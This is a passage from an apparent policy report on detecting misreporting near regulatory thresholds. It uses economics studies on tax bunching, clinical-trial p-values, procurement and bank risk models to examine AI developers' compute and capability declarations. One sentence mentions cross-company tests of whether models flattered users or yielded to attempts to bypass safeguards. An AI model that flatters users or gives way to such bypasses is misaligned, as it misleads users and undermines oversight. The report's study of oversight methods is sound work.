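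The response was stronger among firms whose sales left a paper trail. In sectors such as metal and equipment manufacturing, which sell mostly to other businesses, the average reduction was between €110,000 and €150,000. For retailers, restaurants and hotels it was €60,000 to €70,000. Auditors can do less with cash sales to the public, so a restaurant has less to fear from crossing the threshold, and its smaller response is not evidence of greater honesty. The size of a cluster depends on how much firms want to avoid the threshold, so it can be smallest where misreporting is hardest to catch.

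Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez checked whether the firms had really sold less by looking at their spending. They worked out how materials and wages, each as a share of revenue, should change from just below the threshold to just above it under each of three explanations.

| Explanation for the pile | Materials as a share of revenue | Wages as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Firms produced less | Rises | Rises |
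| Firms hid revenue | Falls | Falls |
| Firms hid revenue, overstated materials and understated wages | Falls | Rises |
| What the accounts showed | Fell from almost 80% to 78% | Rose from 10% to 11% |

The accounts match the third explanation. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez say that the comparison rules out a purely genuine adjustment but does not measure cause and effect, because firms choose which side of the threshold to be on. They could not have ruled out a purely genuine adjustment from the revenue figures alone.

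### P-values in drug trials

Clinical trials share a conventional threshold for statistical significance, a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the drug made no difference. A company with a drug to sell has a strong incentive to get below that threshold.

Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results across Phases*, collected the p-values that sponsors reported to the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov for their trials' main outcomes. They compared phase II trials, which look for early evidence that a drug works, with phase III trials, which are larger and usually come before approval. They found no narrow spike of barely significant results, but a density test showed a jump at the 0.05 threshold in phase III trials run by smaller companies.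 Significant results were also more common in phase III than in phase II.

An innocent explanation for the second pattern is that companies drop drugs that do badly in phase II, so the drugs that reach phase III are better on average. Adda and colleagues linked trials across the two phases and confirmed that good phase II results made a phase III trial more likely. This selection accounted for almost all of the extra significant results from the largest companies, but only part of the excess from smaller ones. The unexplained part is a reason to look harder at smaller sponsors, but it does not show what any of them did.

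AI developers also choose which models to release. If a developer shelves or retrains every model that tests above one of its capability thresholds, its published determinations will all be below that threshold, and they may all be true.

### Other causes of a pile

Clustering at a threshold can be just as sharp when nobody misreports anything. Lu, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching*, studied a Chinese health insurance scheme that stopped reimbursing outpatient care once a patient's spending for the year reached a cap. Patients' spending clustered exactly at the cap. They had gone to the doctor less rather than disguised their spending, since clinics and hospitals filed the claims. At the margin, a patient gave up about 18% of the care they would otherwise have bought.

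In a histogram of declared training compute, a developer that stops training at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to avoid the EU's duties looks the same as one that trains for longer but declares 9 × 10²⁴, because both fall in the same bin.

Round numbers cause piles too. In Pakistan, almost 60% of self-employed people reported their income in whole thousands of rupees, and the tax boundaries were also round numbers. Kleven and Waseem therefore ran a separate analysis of the people who had not rounded. For the full population, they used the piles at equally round numbers with no tax boundary to estimate how much of the pile at each boundary was due to rounding.

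A deeper difficulty is that the analyst has to assume something about the curve's shape. Otherwise, as Rosenman and Rajkumar point out, a pile could be a bump that would have been there anyway. Bertanha and Moreira (2016) prove a formal version of this in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*. For any spike, there is a smooth distribution with a hump so narrow that an analyst with a given sample cannot tell the two apart. If the analyst allows every such distribution as a possible counterfactual, a test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time will also detect real bunching at most 5% of the time, which is no better than accusing 5% of industries at random.

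The proof covers the kind of test most researchers use, in which a tiny change in the data almost never changes the result. It does not cover tests that depend on exact values, such as counting declarations that equal the threshold to the last digit, but rounding can also produce such declarations. So in practice, every bunching estimate assumes that the counterfactual distribution is fairly smooth near the threshold, and the analyst has to defend that assumption with evidence from outside the cluster.

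Firms may be misclassifying themselves even if there is no jump at the threshold. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Ishihara and Sawada, 2020) shows that a density test can rule out harmful manipulation only if everyone who manipulates precisely does so in the same direction. If some firms want to be above the threshold and others below it, their movements can cancel out. This could conceivably happen in AI, because declaring a dangerous capability can also advertise a powerful model.

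They also describe manipulation in which nobody aims at an exact value. If only students who fail an exam may retake it, some will pass the second time, leaving too few marks just below the pass mark. But there will be no spike just above it, because nobody can choose their exact mark. A developer that repeats a dangerous-capability test only when the first result is over its limit would distort its results in the same way, even if it ran each test properly.

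### Thresholds that move

Declared values can cluster just below a threshold because of the threshold itself or because of a nearby round number. The best way to tell which is to check whether the cluster moves when the threshold changes and everything else stays the same, since it will move only if the threshold caused it.

Colombia's purchasing rules come close to this ideal. A public body can use a quick procedure for small purchases and must hold an open tender for many large ones. The law sets both thresholds as multiples of the minimum wage, and the multiples depend on which of five budget bands the body is in. The thresholds therefore differ between bodies and change every January, by between 3.5% and 23%. For bodies in the lowest band, the small-purchase limit rose from 36.4 million pesos in 2024 to 39.9 million in 2025.

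Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño matched 512,237 purchases from 2015 to 2026 with the thresholds that applied to them. They found 49,631 more purchases just below the small-purchase limit than the curve predicted. This excess was 86% of all purchases in the last five percent below the limit. Below the tender threshold, the excess was 3,157 purchases, or 63%. They then looked for bunching at placebo thresholds, where there should be none. The results for the small-purchase limit follow.

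| Where they looked | Excess, in bins (b) |
|---|---|
| The limit that applied | 30.8 |
| The limit from the year before | −1.3 |
| The limit for the year after | −1.1 |
| The limits of other budget bands, on average | −0.9 |
| The same limit, for direct contracts that it does not restrict | 0.4 |

Purchases piled up at each body's own limit for that year and almost nowhere else. Some exempt purchases also clustered slightly at the thresholds, apparently because officials use them as convenient figures when setting budgets. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimate that this habit accounts for roughly a tenth of the main piles. At the tender threshold, they also used a cleaner comparison group, consulting contracts, which follow the same procedure whatever their value. The excess among these contracts was −15 purchases, with a standard error of 17.

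Having several thresholds also lets researchers replace the fitted curve with real data. A purchase of 36 million pesos is just under the limit for a small town but far below the limit for a large ministry, so the ministry has no reason to avoid 37 million. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño used bodies in higher bands to predict what those in the two lowest bands would have done without their own limit. They estimated an excess of 41,165 small purchases, compared with 34,223 from the fitted polynomial for the same bodies. The estimates differ by about a fifth, but both imply very heavy clustering below the limit.

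Chile abolished one of its purchasing thresholds in 2024. In 2025 and 2026, the number of tenders just below the old threshold was slightly lower than the curve predicted. Lu and colleagues could make a similar check because the Chinese insurance cap rose from 600 to 800 yuan between 2011 and 2012. The clustering moved with the cap, and the estimated response at the old cap fell to 1 yuan.

The Colombian data have weaknesses, although all of the following estimates show clustering. For 93% of the sample, the public body declared the threshold itself, though the researchers checked it against the legal bands. When they used only thresholds derived from budget records, b fell from about 31 to 19. It also varied between 14 and 54 depending on the window and the polynomial's degree, while the number of excess purchases varied less, from about 42,000 to 59,000.

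Even this evidence does not show what the officials did. If they had only trimmed purchases that were slightly too large, the shortfall above the threshold would be as large as the excess below it. The shortfall was 80% as large as the excess at the tender threshold, but only 31% as large at the small-purchase limit. Officials may have split large purchases or moved others into the quick procedure from elsewhere, though the researchers found only a little splitting.

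Later increases in the contracts' value are more suggestive. Colombian law allows a public body to increase a contract by up to half its value after awarding it. Of the purchases that bunched below the tender threshold, 46.2% ended up above it. Some officials may have understated the value from the start, but growth alone does not prove this, because many contracts that began above the threshold also grew.

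### Training compute near 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP

Training compute seems well suited to the method because it is a continuous number with exact thresholds. The main public source is Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models and estimates their training compute. By June 2025 it had identified more than 30 models that it believed were above 10²⁵ FLOP, only a handful of which were above 10²⁶.

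A few extra models just below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP could easily be chance. Epoch AI put xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the threshold. If the 30 models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between the threshold and Grok 4, and each bin's upper edge were about 26% higher than its lower edge, each bin would hold fewer than two models. With four times as many models, each would still hold only about seven. In Colombia, by comparison, 43,337 purchases were between half and one and a half times the tender threshold.

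It is also hard to say how many models are near either line, because most of the figures are estimates. Epoch AI grades the estimates by quality and expects the best to be within a factor of three of the true value, the next grade within a factor of ten, and the most speculative within a factor of thirty. A model with a top-grade estimate of 5 × 10²⁴ could therefore be on either side of the EU threshold.

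Errors of that size would spread out any cluster. Suppose nine in ten of the best estimates really are within a factor of three of the true value, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Of the models actually trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 44% would appear to be above the EU threshold of 10²⁵, and only 13% would appear between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, where an analyst would look for them.

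Some developers publish enough detail for a better calculation. Alibaba reported about 72.7 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens for Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth below the EU threshold. The model's size offers an innocent explanation, because developers were already building models with about 70 billion parameters in mid-2023, months before EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵. Standard model sizes can create clusters, much as round numbers do for taxpayers.

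If a cluster did appear just below 10²⁵ FLOP in Epoch AI's data, it would be better evidence that developers had limited their training compute than that they had misreported it. When Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's hardware and training time, its figure does not depend on what the developer told a regulator, so a developer that trained well past the threshold and declared less would still appear above it. A false declaration could add to the cluster only where the estimate relies on the developer's own numbers.

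The EU's official records omit values just below the threshold, where bunching would appear, because developers notify the Commission only of models above it. The AI Office could demand those values, but it would need to ask every developer with a model anywhere near the threshold, because asking only suspects would itself create a cluster in the data.

### Two legal lines as a moving threshold

The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and California sets its at 10²⁶. A large AI developer that sells in both places has no reason to ignore either threshold, so its models cannot be used to estimate what the distribution near one threshold would look like without it. Comparing groups under different thresholds worked in Colombia because each public body faced only its own band's limit.

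Developers with revenue of $500 million or less would be a better comparison group at the 10²⁶ threshold, because they are exempt from most of California's duties. If large developers clustered just below the threshold and small ones did not, the law would be the likely cause. But few small companies can afford a training run of that size. At the 10²⁵ threshold, companies that keep their models out of the EU could be the comparison group, if they did not stay out because of the threshold.

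Both thresholds are also powers of ten, which engineers might choose as targets anyway. An analyst could use 10²⁴ FLOP as a placebo threshold, since the EU's systemic-risk duties do not begin there. A similar cluster at 10²⁴ would suggest that developers favor round numbers. The absence of a cluster would be weaker evidence against this explanation, because the developers who train at that scale are mostly different from those who train at 10²⁶.

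Changes in a threshold over time are more promising in principle, because an analyst can compare periods when it applied with periods when it did not. An American executive order required developers to report models above 10²⁶ operations from October 2023 until January 2025, when President Trump revoked it. California attached new duties to the same threshold a year later. But the first models that Epoch AI placed above 10²⁶ came out in early 2025, after the revocation, and almost no models were near the threshold while the order was in force.

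The Commission can change the EU threshold, which may provide the next opportunity to test whether the law causes clustering. If it raised the threshold to 3 × 10²⁵, say, developers that had been stopping at 9 × 10²⁴ to avoid the duties could train larger models. If the cluster then moved to just below the new threshold, that would be good evidence that the law had caused it. Because compute budgets grow quickly, the analyst would need to compare this shift with changes at compute levels where no threshold had moved.

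Showing that developers had misreported would require data on a second quantity, as it did in Spain. A developer that really trained less should also have used fewer chip-hours and less electricity. If its usage records fit a larger run than it declared, that would be a reason to audit it, though inefficient training could also explain the mismatch.

California's revenue threshold is closer to the Spanish case. But a successful AI company can grow past $500 million in revenue within months, so few are likely to stay just below the threshold long enough to form a cluster.

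### Why capability levels mostly escape the method

Clustering can't be detected from a yes-or-no classification alone, because the classification doesn't show how close the case was to the threshold. OpenAI, for example, declares a model either High or not High. Likewise, under the Article 6(3) exemption, a recruitment tool either performs a "narrow procedural task" or does not. The Pakistani employment categories could be tested for clustering only because the tax return also recorded the percentage they were based on.

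Capability tests produce numbers, such as the share of attack steps that a model completes. But a company usually weighs several tests together with expert opinion, and it may not have decided in advance what score would determine the model's classification. Without a fixed cutoff, an analyst can't check whether scores cluster just below it. An analyst who chose a cutoff after seeing the scores could make almost any set of them look suspicious.

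The exceptions are frameworks with numerical limits. xAI has reported a score of 0.49 on a test for which it had set a limit of 0.50, but a single score can't show clustering. Adda and colleagues could pool thousands of p-values because every trial used the same 0.05 threshold. Capability tests have different scales and limits, but their scores could be combined by first dividing each by its own limit, as the Colombian study did with purchases and their thresholds.

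If developers fixed a limit for each test in advance and published every score, an analyst could divide each score by its limit and look for a cluster just below 1. Developers would also have to publish repeated and abandoned tests. Otherwise, a developer could rerun a test until the model passed and report only the last result.

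## When several firms rate the same thing

Clustering is hard to find when a declaration is a judgement rather than a number. An analyst can instead compare the answers of several firms that have judged the same thing. Differences in the thing itself cannot explain why those answers differ. The best-studied example is banking, where several large banks often lend to the same borrower and each reports its own estimate of the risk to the authorities.

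### Banks that share a loan

Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with capital, mostly its shareholders' money, so that it can absorb losses. The main measure is the Tier 1 ratio, which is core capital divided by risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Under the international Basel II rules, a large bank can use its own models to set those weights. One input is the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower will fail to repay within a year. A bank that lowers its PD estimates needs less capital for the same loans.

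Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used records from an American supervisory programme for large shared loans. Banks adopting Basel II had to report their PDs for these loans every quarter. The study covers 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan and quarter, Plosser and Santos calculated

deviation = the bank's PD − the median PD among the banks reporting on that loan

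If three banks put the same borrower's probability of default at 0.5%, 0.7% and 1.1%, their deviations from the median are −0.2, 0 and +0.4 percentage points. As with the ranking of Medicare insurers, nobody needs to know the borrower's true risk. But here the analyst doesn't have to search for similar cases, because the banks hold the same loan. The method is weaker when only two banks report, as happened for many loans. The median then lies halfway between them, so a bank that reports too low a figure makes the other look too high by the same amount. Averaging each bank's deviations over many loans shared with different banks reduces this problem.

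Some banks consistently reported lower PDs than others. On average, one bank was 25% below the median and another was 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower PDs, by about 7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for each percentage point less in their Tier 1 capital ratio. Across whole loan portfolios, low-capital and high-capital banks differed by up to 100 basis points. The median PD in the sample was only 70 basis points, though a minority of risky loans pulled the average up to 250. Plosser and Santos calculate that a gap of 100 basis points could change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by 33%.

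They considered several innocent explanations:

- Low PDs might affect the capital ratio rather than the other way round. But low PDs raise the ratio, so the banks with the lowest PDs would have had the highest ratios.
- A bank that had just lost money might have learned that its loans were risky. It would then have less capital but higher PDs.
- Banks with little capital might simply be bad at modelling. Bad models would produce errors in both directions.
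- Some banks might tolerate more risk, and so choose to hold less capital and worry less about defaults. Plosser and Santos therefore compared each bank with itself over time. Its PDs still tended to be lower, relative to other banks' PDs, when its capital ratio was lower.
- A bank might pick the loans that it considers safer than other banks do. But the link with capital was even stronger among banks that had just arranged a loan, and those banks have less freedom to pick and choose.

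The link was also stronger for loans that made up a large part of a bank's portfolio, where a lower PD saves more capital, and for loans to private companies, where a bank has more discretion because less information is public.

Plosser and Santos also compared the PDs with the interest rates that the banks charged. A bank that privately believes a borrower's PD is 1.5% but reports 1% will still want to charge for 1.5%, so its interest rate will look high for the risk it reported. Banks with less capital did charge more per unit of reported risk. A bank that was sincerely optimistic but charged the market rate could produce the same result. But the low-capital banks' PDs also explained less of the variation in their interest rates, which optimism alone would not cause. This suggests that the banks set prices using information they had left out of their reported estimates. The evidence here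 is more limited, because only eight banks had arranged enough loans for the comparison.

### Why spread alone proves little

The size of a disagreement is a poor guide to whether anyone is gaming. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, studied 659 loans that at least two of nine large American banks held in May 2011. They used a regression of this form:

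PD = loan effect + bank effect + relationship with the borrower + error

The loan effect absorbs everything about the loan that is the same for every lender. The bank effect is positive if a bank tends to report higher PDs than the median bank on the same loans, and negative if it tends to report lower ones.

In half of all pairs, the two banks' PDs for the same loan differed by more than about 17 basis points, when the median PD was only 36 basis points. In more than a tenth of pairs, they differed by over 100. But most of this disagreement had no consistent direction. Of the eight banks compared with the median bank, only three differed from it by a statistically significant amount, two with lower PDs and one with higher. If a bank's PD is 50 basis points too low on one loan and 50 too high on the next, the errors add to the spread but save the bank little or no capital.

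The banks differed much more consistently in their estimates of loss given default, the share of a loan a bank expects to lose if the borrower defaults. One bank's estimates averaged 12.8 percentage points below the median bank's, and another's averaged 17.4 points above. For identical loans, the bank with the highest estimates would have needed twice as much capital as the bank with the lowest. Even this is weak evidence of gaming, because some banks may recover more than others from borrowers who default. Firestone and Rezende also found that banks with higher loss estimates took smaller shares of the loans, which suggests they believed their own estimates.

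Plosser and Santos had data on both estimates. The bank and the quarter together explained about 21% of the variation in deviations for loss given default, but only 5% for probability of default. Yet only the probability of default estimates had a detectable link with how much capital a bank had, so a supervisor looking for the most consistent disagreement would have investigated the loss estimates and missed that link. An incentive to save capital predicts which banks will report low figures and when, so a pattern that matches the prediction is better evidence of gaming than a larger pattern that doesn't.

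Even so, the comparison misses any bias that all the banks share, as the insurer ranking does. Plosser and Santos cite a German study by Behn, Haselmann and Vig that instead looked at how often the loans defaulted. The banks reported lower PDs for loans whose capital requirement depended on their own models than for loans under a standard formula, but the first group defaulted more often.

### Europe's yearly benchmarking exercise

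Supervisors can arrange such comparisons themselves instead of waiting for banks to share loans. Britain's Financial Services Authority ran an exercise in 2011 in which banks estimated the risk of the same hypothetical portfolio. The EU's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 made a yearly exercise compulsory for banks that use internal models. The European Banking Authority (EBA) defines the benchmark portfolios, the banks submit their models' results, and the EBA reports to national supervisors on how far the results differ.

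The EBA's method depends on the type of loan. Large companies, governments and other banks rarely default, but many banks lend to the same ones, so the EBA can compare different banks' estimates for the same borrower. Banks seldom share mortgage customers or small businesses, but enough of these borrowers default each year for the EBA to compare the estimates with what happened.

The directive requires a national supervisor to find out why a bank's results differ greatly from those of most other banks. The supervisor must order a correction only if the bank's approach clearly produces too low a capital requirement and real differences in risk do not account for it. The directive also forbids supervisors to correct banks in ways that impose a preferred method or encourage herd behaviour. Plosser and Santos raise the similar concern that a bank may report what it expects other banks to report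 if it knows supervisors will compare their estimates. The spread would then shrink without the estimates becoming more accurate.

### The same regression for AI models

An equivalent for AI would have several developers each declare which capability level a given model has reached:

declared level = model effect + b × the declarant's cost of crossing + error

The model effect is one number per model, shared by everyone who rates it, and it accounts for how dangerous the model really is. The cost of crossing is what the declarant would lose if the model counted as over the threshold, such as sales lost to a delayed launch. The coefficient b is the change in the declared level per unit of that cost, so it is zero if cost has no influence. A negative b means that developers with more to lose declare lower levels for the same model, much as banks short of capital reported lower probabilities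 of default.

Suppose two developers would both have to delay a product if a certain model crossed the threshold. One would lose $100 million from the delay and declares level 2, while the other would lose $300 million and declares level 1. The model effect is the same for both, so subtracting one equation from the other removes it and gives a b of −0.5 levels per $100 million. One pair proves little, because the two developers may differ in many other ways. A consistent pattern over many pairs would be the kind of evidence that Plosser and Santos found.

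In practice, only a model's own developer officially declares its level. The regression then has no unique solution, because the model effect can adjust to fit any value of b. If a developer with $300 million at stake declares level 1, the true level may be 1 with b at zero, or it may equally be 2.5 with b at −0.5, since 2.5 − 1.5 is also 1. Adding more models does not help, because each adds its own unknown effect.

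### Frameworks that measure different things

Even if developers rated one another's models, they would use different scales. The table compares the thresholds for biological or similar weapons in five companies' 2025 frameworks, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Company and level | Whom the model would help | What the help is measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Not stated in the threshold |
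| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | The tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | An expert developing a new threat, or someone with a science education developing a known one | Not stated in the threshold |
| Meta, Critical | For known medium-impact weapons, small groups with low or moderate skill | Whether the model "uniquely" enables the outcome |

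The last column can change a model's rating. For example, a model might give a novice real help with a known biological weapon, but no more than several freely available models already give. That is a large increase over the tools of 2021, so the model may be High under OpenAI's framework. It would not be Critical under Meta's, because it does not uniquely enable anything. Both declarations could be right, as with OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing new models with existing AI can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal, because each release raises the baseline for the next.

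The frameworks also differ in the dangers they cover. Google DeepMind's covers harmful manipulation, but OpenAI's and Meta's do not. Meta's covers only cyber, chemical and biological risks, so Meta has no level to declare for a model that can automate AI research.

Where companies do cover the same danger, they use words that leave much to judgement. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include most of the largest developers. Its brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that every biological threshold requires help that is "significant", "meaningful" or "material". None of these words has an agreed definition. The Forum's later report, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), finds the same vagueness in several cyber thresholds. It also lists nine public tests that the Forum's members cite, but no test was cited by more than three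 of the six companies.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the frameworks leave open. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, each from 0% to 100%. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance, or stating how much risk it would accept. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on setting numerical capability thresholds.

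A low score does not mean that a company is gaming its declarations. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices, and the scores reflect what a framework contains rather than what the company does. But the low scores on thresholds point to a serious obstacle for outsiders comparing declarations. If a framework does not specify how much help is "meaningful", an outsider cannot work out what level another company's model would receive under it.

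Some commitments also depend on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues note that under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same capability without equivalent protection. A competitor's behaviour could therefore change how burdensome it is for Anthropic to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, even if Anthropic and its model stayed the same. An analyst would have to include this in the regression's cost term.

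Raters with less at stake disagree too. Stelling and colleagues and another group, AI Lab Watch, both gave Google DeepMind 20%, but Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and AI Lab Watch gave it 5%. Much of the difference arises because AI Lab Watch also considered evidence outside the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI and disclose that it helped G42 write the framework they ranked third. Anyone comparing developers' ratings has to allow for ordinary disagreement of this size before attributing a gap to incentives.

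A common scale may be achievable for some risks. For cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues propose that all companies apply extra safeguards to, at a minimum, any model that completes the simulated network attack at least once with a budget of 100 million tokens. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview would both have met that threshold. For automated AI research, they propose a threshold of making AI progress at least five times faster than its trend for three months, which they argue is compatible with the wording of all three companies they studied. They could not set a minimum for biological weapons because no single existing test covers the whole process of making and using one, is widely accepted, and is still hard enough to separate the best models.

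### Developers testing one another's models

Some developers have already tested competitors' models. For its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta ran the same cyber, chemical and biological tests on its own Code World Model (CWM) and three models whose weights anyone can download: Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick. CWM solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges, and the others solved between 7 and 11. On a test of practical virology knowledge, CWM scored about 24% and gpt-oss-120b about 41%. Meta concluded that CWM added little to the risks already present and declared it "moderate".

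Meta did not assign a risk level to the other companies' models, so there are still no two declarations about one model to compare. Its method also gives it an unusual incentive to get strong results from competitors' models, because it judges CWM against models that are already available, and CWM looks safer when they score higher. A company wanting a low level for its own model would choose powerful comparison models and test them thoroughly. Qwen3-Coder, for example, has fifteen times as many parameters as CWM. This is not evidence of bad faith, since Meta used the other developers' recommended settings and reported that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave only general advice on the hacking challenges, which may have lowered its score.

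In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published results from running their own safety tests on the other's models. The tests mainly covered how the models behaved, such as whether they flattered users or gave in to attempts to bypass their safeguards. Neither company declared which capability level the other's models had reached.

If two developers each rated both of their models on the same scale, we could learn more from the ratings than from either company's declaration alone. In this invented example, a higher number means a more dangerous model.

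| | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A's rating | 1 | 3 |
| Developer B's rating | 2 | 2 |

Developer A rates its own model one level lower than B does. A might simply be more lenient, but then it would also give B's model a lower rating than B does, and it gives a higher one. General leniency cancels out in this comparison:

(A's rating of A − B's rating of A) − (A's rating of B − B's rating of B) = (1 − 2) − (3 − 2) = −2

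The result shows that, between them, the companies favour their own models over their competitor's by two levels, but not which company is responsible. Banks that share a loan all save capital by rating it as safe, but a developer gains nothing from a low rating of a competitor's model and might prefer a high one.

A rater with no stake in either model could resolve this. If it put both models at level 2, it would agree with B on both, and the whole discrepancy would come from A. If it put A's model at 2 and B's at 3, each company would have underrated its own model by one level. Government AI institutes could fill this role. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), their international network published three joint testing exercises in 2024 and 2025.

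The remaining gap could have an innocent cause. A developer knows its own model better than a competitor's, and may have evidence that the other raters lack. The raters would need to share their test results before anyone could treat the gap as favouritism.

### Rating a common reference model

A regulator could adapt the European banking exercise by giving every developer the same AI model and asking which level it would reach under that developer's own framework. Each developer would submit a level, its test results and its reasoning. The regulator would need to collect all the answers before revealing any, so that developers could not copy one another. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests comparing new models with a reference model, but only to see whether a new model is much more capable.

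Such an exercise would show how strict each developer is when little is at stake. It would not estimate b, because declaring a high level for somebody else's model has almost no consequences for the developer, but the regulator could compare the result with the developer's declarations about its own models. Suppose a company classifies the reference model as High, and six months later declares that its own new model is below High, although the new model does better on every test the company used. Unless its framework has changed, the company would have to explain the difference.

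A developer planning ahead might rate the reference model low to avoid this trap. But it would then risk standing out as more lenient than its competitors, and the regulator could ask why, as bank supervisors do with outliers. If all the developers rated it low, none would stand out, so the regulator could also have someone with no product to sell rate the model.

If the model the developers rate is far below every threshold, they will all give the same answer and the regulator will learn nothing about how they treat borderline cases. A model close to a threshold would be more informative but more dangerous to share, so developers might have to test it on the regulator's computers. Using several models of different strengths would show roughly where each developer draws the line.

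The exercise would be easier to run for the EU's risk tiers, because a written description can replace a model. An authority could send twenty vendors the same instructions, advertising and technical documentation for a recruitment tool and ask whether the Article 6(3) exemption applies. If nearly all of them called the tool high-risk but several claimed the exemption for their own very similar products, the authority would have reason to examine those products' registrations. If the vendors split evenly, the rule would probably be unclear, and differences between their real declarations would be weak evidence of gaming.

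## When one firm declares to several authorities

An analyst who wants several companies to rate the same product needs their cooperation, but not if someone has already described the same thing to two different readers and only one of the descriptions costs money. Trade statistics are the classic case. Every shipment between two countries should appear as an export in one country's records and as an import in the other's. Economists call these paired figures mirror statistics.

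### Missing imports in China

Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared what Hong Kong recorded as exports to mainland China in 1998 with what China recorded as imports from Hong Kong. The Chinese record determined how much import tax a trader owed and the Hong Kong record did not, so they treated Hong Kong's figure as the true one. For each of 1,663 narrowly defined products, they calculated

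gap = log(exports recorded in Hong Kong) − log(imports recorded in China)

and checked whether it grew with the Chinese tax on that product, meaning the tariff plus value-added tax. It did, by about 3% for each extra percentage point of tax. Suppose Hong Kong exported equal amounts of two products. At that rate, if China recorded $100 million of the one taxed at 30%, it would record only about $75 million of the one taxed at 40%.

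Careless record-keeping should affect lightly and heavily taxed products alike, but the tax made little difference at low rates and far more above the median rate of 34%. A higher official rate had roughly no effect on products wholly exempt from tariffs.

Importers could shrink their tax bill by understating a product's price or quantity, or by calling it something else. Chinese tariffs often differed between close relatives. The rate on a machine tool, for instance, depended mainly on whether the tool was numerically controlled. To look for relabelling, Fisman and Wei added the average tax on the other products in the same family:

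gap = α + β₁ × (tax on the product) + β₂ × (average tax on similar products) + error

If importers relabel goods, β₂ should be negative, because relabelling is more profitable when a product's neighbours are taxed less. The estimates ranged from −3 to −4.6. If two products had the same tax but one had neighbours taxed ten percentage points less, the ratio of Hong Kong's figure to China's would be at least a third higher for that product.

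The data on quantities also suggest that most of the goods passed through Chinese customs under a lower-taxed heading. A product's own tax had no detectable effect on the gap in quantities until the equation included the tax on neighbouring products. The two effects were then about equal and opposite, so a tax increase across a whole family of products would leave the quantity gap roughly unchanged.

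Of the results from outside AI, this one is the closest parallel to choosing a cheaper risk class. An importer who files a costly machine under the code for a similar product does much the same as a vendor who files a tool that ranks job applicants under "narrow procedural task".

In 1996, for example, the highest and lowest taxes within a furniture family differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the reporting gap was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed items. China made furniture taxes uniform in 1997, and that 64% difference fell to about 3%. Across all products, changes in tax between 1997 and 1998 were also correlated with changes in the reporting gap, although the evidence for relabelling was weaker and significant only at the 10% level.

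### Innocent reasons for a gap

Two honest records of the same trade rarely match. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out. A shipment that leaves in December may arrive in January. Hong Kong sometimes counted machines while China weighed them, and Fisman and Wei left those products out of their comparison of quantities.

Re-exports were the biggest problem. Hong Kong re-exported more than five times as much merchandise from elsewhere as it exported directly, and Chinese customs sometimes recorded these goods as coming from Hong Kong. For a typical product, China therefore recorded more imports from Hong Kong than Hong Kong had directly exported, which made the average gap negative. The size of the gap alone would have suggested no evasion.

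Fisman and Wei argued that this error could not produce their result, because the same tariff applied whichever route the goods took. They later found, with a colleague, that the share of goods travelling through Hong Kong rose with the Chinese tariff, even though the detour brought no legal saving. That complicates their argument but probably does not overturn it, because misrecorded re-exports would then inflate China's import figures most for heavily taxed products, which would make the gap look smaller.

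The method identifies products with suspicious records, not dishonest importers. A customs officer would still have to open the crates.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

AI developers also describe their safety practices to more than one reader, in voluntary policies and in frameworks written for California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a voluntary document and wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) for SB 53 and other legal requirements. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the RSP reflects what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

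Gallagher calls the FCF "significantly thinner" in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. The table compares the documents, using the 2026 version of the RSP.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Legal compliance document |
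| Risk categories | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation |
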